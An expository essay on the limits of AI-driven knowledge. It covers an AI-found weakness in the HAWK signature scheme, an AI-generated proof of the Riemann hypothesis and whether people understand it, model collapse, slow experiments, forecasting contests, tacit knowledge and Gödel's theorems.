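AI has also made discoveries in cryptography, where people can test a claimed attack directly. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist attacks by quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. In July 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, as Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

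Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits would therefore make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Their withdrawal is strong confirmation of the attack, because they had more reason than anyone to look for a mistake in it. Someone could have found the weakness earlier and kept it secret, but no one had published it. The discovery was useful because it came before anyone had deployed HAWK.

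Laboratory findings take longer to confirm than proofs. Software can check a proof in hours, but an experiment needs equipment, materials and usually people, and it can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. In a sixth field, Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents could only propose experiments, and nobody had carried them out when the researchers released the work in September.

### Sarnak's AlphaZero Test

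All of these systems learned from human mathematics before they discovered anything. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a test that would remove this help. He calls it the AlphaZero Test, after the program that learned chess and Go from the rules alone. A prover would get no outside data or theory, only the Ramanujan conjecture as Srinivasa Ramanujan stated it, and would have to determine whether it is true. Sarnak described the test in a lecture in January 2025 and in print in August 2026, and Gamburd also describes it.

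The conjecture takes little space to state. Multiply out the infinite product

q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴ … = q − 24q² + 252q³ − …

and write τ(n) for the number in front of qⁿ, so that τ(2) is −24. Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the size of τ(p) is at most 2p to the power 11/2. For p = 2 the limit is about 90.5, and 24 is well below it. A computer can confirm as many cases as it has time for, but that doesn't prove the rest. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974, using theories in geometry that other mathematicians had spent decades building and that seem to have nothing to do with the product.

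Sarnak predicts that the prover will fail on this theorem and on most others whose known proofs depend on abstract theories. He expects provers to produce only "the elementary statistical derivatives of the theories" that people have made, much as chess engines extend human chess theory.

No 2026 result tests the first prediction. Claude and OpenAI's models had read a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, Claude's agents searched the literature as they worked, and the Riemann proof relies on definitions that people wrote for Mathlib. Systems that succeed with human theories could still fail without them. Another reason to expect failure for now is that a prover starting from nothing would have almost no successes to learn from. It would have to invent a long series of easier questions for itself, as the self-teaching models did with programming tasks, and develop some of the answers into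 theories.

The test is also harder than it may look, because no individual mathematician could pass it. Deligne couldn't have proved the conjecture if he had grown up without other people's mathematics. Mathematicians developed the theories together over centuries, so the test compares AI with humanity as a whole. To pass, a prover would have to rebuild a large part of modern mathematics or find a way to do without it, so it could fail and still be better than any living mathematician.

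The year's results are a better test of Sarnak's second prediction, that AI will only extend human theories in elementary ways. The August result fits the prediction fairly well, since it combined recent human work with a short argument about matrices. The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Williams reports that in March Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said mathematicians value such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge's note describes connections of that kind, and "elementary derivative" seems a poor term for them. But until mathematicians have worked through the argument, nobody can say whether it contains a new theory or a very long combination of old ones.

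Predictions about what AI cannot prove have held up poorly. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Sarnak wrote that if he turned out to be wrong, mathematicians would know that important statements were true without understanding why. Mathematicians are already in that position with the Riemann hypothesis, although no one has given a machine Sarnak's test.

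## Does human knowledge grow if nobody understands the result?

By early December 2026, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody fully understood its proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Buzzard had explained the difference to Fortune (2026) in July. He described understanding a result as getting it to "fit in your brain", so that you can rebuild it from its central idea whenever you need it. If someone claims that 131 × 137 is four million, a calculator shows that the answer is 17,947. Buzzard can reject the claim without a calculator because the product of two odd numbers is always odd. Unlike the calculator's answer, his reason applies to every pair of odd numbers. Philosophers disagree about what this kind of understanding is.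 An essay in Boston Review contrasts accounts that define it as reconstructing the plan behind a proof with accounts that define it as having certain reasoning abilities.

Even without understanding the proof, people gained knowledge from it. Number theorists had published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised version. For example, Gary Miller showed in 1976 that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalised hypothesis is true. The new proof removed this assumption from all these theorems at once, so people now know more facts and can rely on some methods that they previously had to use on trust.

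### Does a proof have to make sense to people?

Two philosophers, De Toffoli and Duede, think this leaves out what proofs are for. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, published in December 2026, they argued that a proof must be something people can follow, share and learn from. They start from the difference between proof and scientific evidence. A physicist who accepts a colleague's measurement usually has to trust the colleague, but a mathematician can in principle check a proof alone, and so gets a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. Proofs can provide that kind of reason only if people can understand them and pass them on.

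Ordinary proofs have gaps and often small mistakes. The usual explanation for why they still establish their conclusions is that someone could, in principle, expand them into formal proofs. On that view, a readable proof is a convenient approximation of the ideal, formal one. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of formal proofs from AI should make mathematicians reconsider this ideal and ask what they want from proofs.

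De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is weaker than their point about insight. A sceptic can download the Riemann code and run any of several checkers on it. Mathematicians also often use theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and De Toffoli and Duede accept that people have to trust one another outside their own fields. But someone who spent decades checking all 17 million lines by hand, and so no longer had to take anyone's word that the hypothesis is true, might still have no idea why it is.

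Weatherall and Wolfson argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable as a source of knowledge. Both claims are plausible. A flawed proof can introduce a method that other people repair and use for decades, and readers may learn nothing from a correct proof except that the theorem holds.

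A checked proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it may not settle whether human knowledge has grown. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), written on the day of the announcement, objected that no mathematician could confirm the proof with full certainty. Independent checks largely answered this objection a day later. The association's other objection is harder to answer. The association values the hypothesis for guiding the development of large areas of mathematics, and it argues that the new proof does not advance understanding in the same way.

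The people who checked the proof don't really dispute this. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it, they said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, takes a similar position in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It says the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding", and it expects reaching that understanding to be arduous. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the code should be called a proof, and much less about what people have learned from it.

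### What happened with earlier computer proofs

Mathematicians had a similar argument about the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and used a computer to confirm that none of these could appear in the smallest possible map that needed five colours. Nobody could realistically check all the cases by hand.

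*Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) reports that this proof and a later one about the densest way to stack equal balls were controversial at first. Mathematicians came to accept them after agreeing on new standards, which required authors to publish code that others could rerun, separate the calculations from the rest of the argument, and provide data for cross-checks.

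This history suggests that people will accept the Riemann proof as correct, and most already do. It is less useful for predicting whether they will understand it. Appel and Haken devised the strategy for the four-colour proof themselves and could explain it to colleagues, so the long list of cases was the only part people couldn't work through. People now have to recover much of the Riemann proof's strategy. Acceptance doesn't guarantee a better explanation either, because the new versions of the four-colour proof from 1997 and 2005 still needed a computer.

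Klowden and Tao worry that a system trained only to produce correct proofs may write "odorless" ones. An experienced mathematician can often sense from a human proof which step matters most and whether the method would work elsewhere. An odorless proof passes every check but lacks these signs. Not all AI proofs are like this. Physics World reports that a language model solved an Erdős problem that had been open for 60 years. People had always started from probability theory, but the model abandoned it, and its argument took less than a page.

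### Tao's five stages

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) describes solving a problem as a process with five stages, of which finding the proof is only the first. He arrives at the stages by asking what mathematicians want and finding each simple answer inadequate. They want more than purported solutions, since they regularly receive false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis by email. Verifying a proof is not enough either, because it may still be one that nobody can follow. Even a clear paper contributes little if other mathematicians never use it.

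| Stage | What it involves | The Riemann proof by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Finding a proof | Released on 20 November |
| Verifying | Confirming that every step is valid | Certified on 21 November |
| Communicating | Writing the argument so that specialists can follow it | Partial drafts |
| Digesting | Other mathematicians accept the result and use its ideas | Barely begun |
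| Making canonical | Finding the best proof and the natural general statement, and teaching them to students | Not begun |

Tao uses "digestion" to mean the work a community does to understand, explain and use a new result. Digestion is a matter of degree. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results from most to least digested. As Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, a readable proof about the flow of frictionless fluids came first, a readable but incomplete proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came second, and the Riemann proof, which existed only as code, came last.

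Tao thinks the last stages are slow and human because no author can complete them alone. Other people have to decide that a result is worth their time, and referees review papers voluntarily and with little credit. Textbooks take even longer because they depend on broad agreement about which definitions and proofs are the right ones. Tao considers this the most valuable part of the process because many applications become possible only after it.

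Better writing helps, but Tao argues that a proof can also be too polished. When a human author apologises for an ugly step or states one lemma with unusual care, readers can tell where the difficulty lies. Software that polishes every paragraph equally removes these signs. As a young man, Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through his papers and covering them with frustrated notes. He concludes that mathematicians should regard a proof as incomplete if nobody can properly explain it, even after a computer has verified it.

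He also points out that AI's success in mathematics depends on this slow work, because models learn from theories that people rebuilt and simplified over centuries. This has been true so far, and the Riemann proof still relied on definitions that people had written for Mathlib. But AI may not always need people to do this. AlphaProof learned mostly from proofs it had found itself, and future systems might also learn from theories they have simplified themselves. However, no verifier can check whether a definition is the right one. A program could measure how much a new definition shortens existing proofs, but a definition that shortens old proofs may not lead to new ideas.

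### Can AI do the explaining?

The written version of the Riemann proof was far too long for anyone to read. Alpöge first said it ran to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that this was a joke and that it was really about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). He also said that most of the argument was probably unnecessary.

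AI helped people start to understand the proof almost immediately. Within ten days, McBurnett reports, Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had directed Claude to draft a readable 73-page account, which lists the steps it takes on trust. Bartosz Naskręcki had built an interactive map that links the argument to the code. The company Axiom had extended the method to further families of functions, though the extension still depends on three published theorems. People and AI could evidently use the proof before anyone fully understood it.

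AI also helped referee Alessandro Masullo's rival proof. About ninety people and their coding agents translated his 940 pages into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that his whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, so the argument is circular. McBurnett notes that no journal could have refereed the draft so quickly or in such depth.

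The explanations are less impressive so far. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide to the proof, and its second version, posted two days after the announcement, had 265 pages. The proof depends on one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes. The guide derives this inequality from thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. Readers can see how the pieces fit together, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the main inequality.

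Tao calls AI's record on exposition decidedly mixed. The grammar is nearly flawless, but the text often explains trivial steps at length and the new ones too briefly. A readable account can also differ from the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. Someone who studied the written proof would have learned an argument that nobody had formally verified.

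AI has probably made more progress on shortening, refereeing and extending proofs than on explaining them, because a computer can check the results. It can't check whether an explanation gives a reader insight. But models can write acceptable proofs of ordinary length. In the First Proof test, experts graded the solutions on exposition as well as correctness, and most of the problems received a passing solution.

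Whether AI could take over digestion completely depends partly on what "digestion" means. If it means people understanding a result, AI can help but can't do it for them, just as a tutor can't learn for a student. If it means organising new results so that somebody can build on them, AI systems could eventually do it for one another, and mathematics could advance without most people keeping up. For now, people still want to understand. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects that distilling its ideas will take years.

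### What chess and Go players learned from AI

A formal proof at least contains every step of the argument, but what AlphaZero learned about chess is stored only in the parameters of its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to people.

When AlphaZero evaluates a position, its network produces a long list of internal numbers. Researchers compared these numbers along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it rejected, looking for a weighted sum that stayed higher along the preferred line. They treated each such sum as a candidate concept and kept it only if it passed two tests. First, training on examples of the concept had to make an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero better at finding the right moves in new positions.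 Second, the concept had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than those of strong human players, which suggested that people didn't already use it.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, by 6 to 42 percentage points. They learned from examples alone, since nobody had put the concepts into words.

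The result is encouraging but very small. Each grandmaster solved only about a dozen puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra puzzle. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to this kind of puzzle. The researchers had also selected concepts that another network could learn from examples. Some of AlphaZero's knowledge is therefore probably teachable, but the study can't show how much.

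Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate how the player's chance of winning after each move compared with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. Professionals also began to play more moves that had no precedent in the recorded games, and these new moves became associated with better decisions.

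Players clearly improved by the program's standard, but they may not have understood more. A professional who memorised an unusual opening from a program would be scored as playing a better and new move. The study also compares play before and after AI arrived but has no comparison group of professionals without access to it, so other changes in training could have contributed. Still, a professional who wants to know why a move is bad can test it against the program as often as necessary. Few other fields let people learn from a superhuman system so easily.

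### Is anything beyond human understanding?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are universal explainers, meaning that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Part of his argument comes from the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can follow the same steps. If understanding is a kind of computation, an AI system can't have a kind of understanding that people can't reach. Its only advantages would be speed and memory, and people can make up for both with tools.

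In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind cognitively closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of it. A monkey can't grasp what an electron is, and McGinn sees no reason to think human minds lack similar limits. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences by introspection and the brain by observing it, and he argues that neither method can supply the concept needed to connect the two.

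Deutsch's side can answer that the monkey is a poor comparison, because monkeys don't build explanations in language, whereas people can invent new concepts whenever the old ones fail. That is a good reason to doubt that human limits are like a monkey's. But the argument from computation proves less than it seems to, because being able to follow any program may not be enough to understand what it does. The woman who checked 17 million lines by hand carried out every step and still didn't understand the result.

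McGinn's view has a different weakness, which is that it has no known confirmed case. A question that is closed to human minds looks like one that people haven't answered yet, and many questions that once seemed hopeless were later answered. If an AI system had a theory of consciousness that made correct predictions, and people still couldn't grasp it after generations of teaching, that would be evidence for McGinn, but this hasn't happened.

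Most of the difficulty with the Riemann proof comes from its length. At ten pages every working day, one person would need about 24 years to get through its 60,000 pages. More time, better notes or a shorter proof would all help, which they wouldn't if the subject were beyond human understanding. The shorter Lean proof, posted five days after the first, has already removed much of this obstacle.

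Limits of time and memory can still be permanent in practice. Logicians have shown that the length of a theorem's shortest proof has no upper limit that can be computed from the length of its statement. Within a given set of axioms, some one-line theorems therefore have only proofs that are too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. New axioms can sometimes shorten such proofs, but people would need a reason to believe them.

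There is also a limit to how much people can learn collectively. OpenAI released hundreds of results in October. If 360 results each take a specialist one month to understand, one person would need 30 years to get through them. A thousand mathematicians could finish within a month if they did nothing else, but AI systems could produce another batch in the meantime. Tao expects proofs to pile up at every stage, faster than people can verify them, write them up, referee them or work them into textbooks. Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand any one of these results, the share they do understand could keep falling.

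## What could stop AI from learning everything worth knowing?

AI could run short of data, have to wait for slow experiments, or need knowledge that people have never written down. Some events may be unpredictable, and some questions may have no answer that any method can find. A limit like these gives people a lasting advantage over AI only if it is permanent and restricts AI more than it restricts people.

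### Running out of human text

The supply of human text for language models to learn from is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the usable public supply is worth about 300 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. The figure allows for training on the same text several times, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. At about 0.8 English words per token, 80,000 people reading eight hours a day would need 60 years to read 300 trillion tokens.

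The researchers expected developers to be using the whole supply of text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers often overtrain small models, meaning they train them on more text than would be most efficient, because small models cost less to run. The researchers expected the text to last until 2027 with modest overtraining, and only until 2025 with extreme overtraining.

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, and that a model can reread its training data several times without much harm. The date therefore depends on training methods as well as how much people write.

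Running out of new text would not stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers could still improve models by making them larger and training them on the same text. Before levelling off, the gains could match those from about a hundred times more computing power. After that, developers would need to train on AI-generated text, use other kinds of data such as video, or find ways for models to learn more from the same amount of text. The researchers expected these efforts to succeed.

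The limited supply of text holds AI back more than people, who learn to speak and reason from a tiny fraction of the text AI uses. That people can learn from so little is a reason to think the limit is temporary. But a more efficient AI would still need experiments to discover what can't be inferred from existing text.

### When models learn from their own output

If AI-generated text replaces human text as training material, models may get worse. Shumailov and colleagues described this process, called model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Suppose a rare word appears in one sentence in a thousand, and a model learns from a sample of 1,000 sentences. There is a 37 per cent chance that the sample doesn't contain the word (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it doesn't, and the model copies the frequencies it sees, the model never writes the word, and neither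 does any later model that learns only from its output. Rare words and unusual ideas vanish first, and eventually the text bears little relation to the original. In one of their tests, a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours by the ninth generation.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides the limited sample. The model may be too simple to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model. Each generation of models passes its errors on to the next.

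Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers don't have to throw the original data away. Discarding it lets errors accumulate. Suppose a program estimates the average height in a country from 100 people, a sample that typically gives an error of 1 cm. It then generates 100 imaginary heights around its estimate, spread out as much as the real ones, and a second program learns only from those. If this process repeats, each generation adds a new independent error of about the same size. The squares of independent errors add up, so the typical error after n generations is √n cm, or 10 cm after 100 generations.

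Now let each program learn from all the heights so far, both real and imaginary. In generation n, the newest heights are only 1/n of the data, so they typically move the estimate by only 1/n cm. The typical error is then

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

and it never exceeds 1.3 cm, however many generations follow. The real heights meanwhile shrink to a tiny share of the data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a more general version of this case, in which the programs also have to estimate how spread out the data are, and gives a criterion that separates collapse from stability.

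Researchers disagree about how far this result extends. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that keeping the old data only delays collapse, and other work in which collapse persists when real and generated data are mixed. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), the outcome depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains and how the training set grows. Much of this theory concerns models far simpler than a language model, so it is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for predicting what will happen to the next commercial system.

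Checking generated data against an outside source of truth helps more than any particular mixture of human and generated data. AlphaZero could learn from self-play without collapsing because the rules determined who had won each game. *SynthSentry* (2026) cites similar results for language models, whose generated data became useful again once something could verify it. It also notes that the usual remedies assume a developer who controls the process, knows which model wrote the text or has reliable labels. Someone who collects pages from the web may have none of these. Model collapse is a serious problem for developers who copy data carelessly, but those who keep an archive of human text and check new data can largely avoid it.

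### Waiting for experiments

Much of science depends on measurements that nobody has made yet. Connor Coley, a chemist who works on AI for designing molecules, says in *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (2026) that AI has sped up design, but that a lack of ideas was not what held the field back. A person or machine still has to make and test the molecules.

Automated laboratories now do some of this work. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots run materials science experiments while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks had the language model GPT-5 design experiments for Ginkgo's robots, aiming to improve a method of making proteins outside living cells. AlgeriaTech's *The Experiment That Ran Itself* reports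 that they tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months.

That is an enormous number of mixtures, but the model had only five chances to learn from one round before designing the next. AlphaZero, by contrast, kept improving over millions of games within hours. Robots can run thousands of experiments side by side, but that helps much less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

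Ordinary practical work also takes time. Staff at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built an AI system to translate scientists' goals into robot instructions because setting up an experiment was "surprisingly slow", according to the laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026). R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world* cites a survey in which only 1 per cent of life-science professionals said AI had value in the wet lab, where people handle chemicals and living material. By contrast, 54 per cent said it was benefiting teams working on regulatory documents. The 1 per cent figure reflects how few laboratories have adopted AI more than what AI could do there.

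Better thinking can shorten the wait by reducing the number of experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 ingredients spoils a reaction. Testing them one at a time could take 999 experiments, but a chemist who tests half the remaining ingredients together each time needs only ten. A quick measurement can also sometimes replace a slow one. But if a drug takes twelve years to develop, and nine of those are spent growing cells and watching patients, a system that did all the thinking instantly would still need nine years.

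A trial that measures survival after five years takes at least five years. Researchers can use an early sign instead, such as a change in the blood, but first somebody has to wait to see whether the sign predicts survival. This limit is permanent and applies to people as much as to AI, but it slows the growth of knowledge rather than stopping it. No experiment can recover facts that left no trace, such as what a particular Roman baker ate on his tenth birthday.

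### What nobody can predict

A forecast made with perfect knowledge of the rules can still fail because of a tiny error in the starting measurement. Suppose the rule is to take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by ten, drop the part before the decimal point, and repeat. The true starting value is 0.123456, but a good instrument reads 0.1235.

| Step | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.123456 | 0.1235 |
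| 1 | 0.23456 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.3456 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.456 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0 |

If the error in a forecast grows tenfold at each step and makes the forecast useless by the fourth, an instrument a million times more precise would add only six useful steps. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small differences chaos, and weather is chaotic. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* quotes the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's conclusion that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent". Better instruments and more intelligence extend a weather forecast, but each further extension takes more effort.

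Other events may be random in themselves. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, which a forecaster can reduce, from randomness in the event, which no forecaster can. One common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, makes the difference easy to see. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecast is f, the average score is

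p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Skill can remove a forecaster's own error, but not the part of the score that comes from chance. For an event with a true probability of 70 per cent, a perfect forecaster gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, and somebody who says 60 per cent gets 0.22. Two forecasters can therefore get similar scores either because they are equally skilled or because most of each score comes from chance.

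### Have forecasters reached the ceiling?

AI caught up with the best human forecasters in 2026. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems assign probabilities to future events, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. AI systems took the top two places in September, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won before. During the contest, forecasters on the site put the chance of an AI win at 15 per cent, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

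Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question for each season. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
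| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Chance could easily explain the small summer gap, but a tie on this many questions doesn't show that the teams are exactly equal. For the spring contest, which had 99 shared questions, Metaculus estimated that the bot team's true score was between about −4.9 and 2.4. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

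A second comparison gave a similar result. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

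Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price reflects how likely they think each one is. Entrants receive the current price along with the question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had clearly beaten the market price. The leading AI system and the superforecasters both came close, but anyone could come close by copying the price.

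The tie could mean that events are only so predictable and that people had already nearly reached the limit. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, because most of the remaining error is chance. Daniel Reeves supports the idea with a study he co-wrote in 2010, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports results and 6 per cent on film takings.

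Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, that sport is a poor guide because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. He calculates that professional forecasters on Metaculus improve on a guess of 50 per cent by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' improvement in sport. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go well beyond the best people.

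Even so, Alexander expects AI's advantage to be limited. Suppose a market gives a 50 per cent chance to events that will happen. He estimates that AI would give them 54 per cent on average if its final lead over people is about as large as the markets' lead over simple models, and 62 per cent if its lead is more like the one it has in chess.

The tie is weak evidence for a ceiling, because bots that are improving quickly have to draw level before they can pull ahead, and these were 20 points behind a year earlier. They also still make mistakes that have nothing to do with chance. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, points out that they can't always read web pages that people can (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026), and sometimes apply probability incorrectly. Combining bots also seemed to help. In the spring the top bot scored −4.5 alone,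 while teams of two to ten scored around −2. The difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, the top bot was not at the ceiling, because averaging can't improve a forecast that is already as good as possible.

Forecasters clearly have room to improve at predicting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The Riemann hypothesis was proved that November. One surprise proves little, since events with a 5 per cent chance do happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI every year. If these errors were due to chance, some would be overestimates.

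Forecasting contests also leave out some of the most useful questions, such as what would happen if a government adopted a policy. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems had done significantly worse on these "what if" questions. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

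There is a permanent limit to what can be predicted, but nobody knows where it is. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) says the same about social events in general. The limit applies to people as well as AI.

### Knowledge that people can't or don't write down

Most of what a cyclist knows about staying upright is not in any book. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A joiner's feel for the chisel is also tacit, so a model won't learn it from anything joiners have written.

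For a long time, this looked like a barrier to automation. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* quotes a 2013 economics paper by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could write rules for. Neural networks have since learned many tasks whose rules nobody can state, such as recognising a face. They learn from examples, much as an apprentice does, so a skill doesn't need to be put into words if a machine can observe or practise it. The joiner's touch is still difficult because a robot needs good sensors, a hand that can feel the wood and a lot of practice. These engineering problems will probably delay AI rather than stop it.

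A machine may also not need the same tacit knowledge as people. De Neufville says language models lack the sense of how things tend to go that people get from life experience, but he thinks this matters less in forecasting than he used to. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long. For one question about an election in Ethiopia, Preseen's system read official results in Amharic. De Neufville estimates that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

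In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could ever collect some facts, because they are scattered among millions of people and go out of date quickly. For example, a shipper knows which boat will leave half empty on Tuesday, and a shopkeeper knows which customer is about to move away. Prices let people act on such facts anyway. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

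AI can collect more of these facts than Hayek's planner could. Sensors can measure how full every boat is, and millions of copies of a model can talk to people and share what they learn. But the shopkeeper's customer may not want to tell anyone her plans, or may not have decided yet. People also have reasons to mislead, as when a buyer hides how much he would pay. Hayek's argument therefore does show an advantage for people, because each of them knows things about their own life that nobody else does. This is the most durable of the limits that favour people, and privacy laws can make it last longer. It affects whether AI could know everything that humanity jointly knows, but has little effect on whether AI can surpass people in physics.

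### What logic rules out

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, somebody could use it to write another program, D. D would read the code of any program and use H to check whether that program would stop if it were given its own code. If H's result was yes, D would run forever, and if it was no, D would stop. When given its own code, D would therefore do the opposite of H's result. H would be wrong about D, so H can't exist.

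Five years earlier, Kurt Gödel had proved a related theorem about mathematics. If a computer could list a set of axioms, and those axioms never lead to a contradiction and are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved from them. An AI system that reasons from one fixed set of axioms of this kind therefore can't prove every truth of arithmetic, even with unlimited time.

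The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem puts people above machines. For any such set of axioms, Gödel's method produces a statement that the axioms can't prove but that a person can see is true. The argument is weak because the person has to know that the axioms never lead to a contradiction. People have good reason to believe this about simple axioms, but they would have no way to tell for a set as complicated as the workings of a whole mind, so they would be in the same position as the machine. Gödel's theorem also applies only to consistent axioms, and people contradict themselves. Turing had already observed in 1950 that nobody had shown that human minds were free of such limits.

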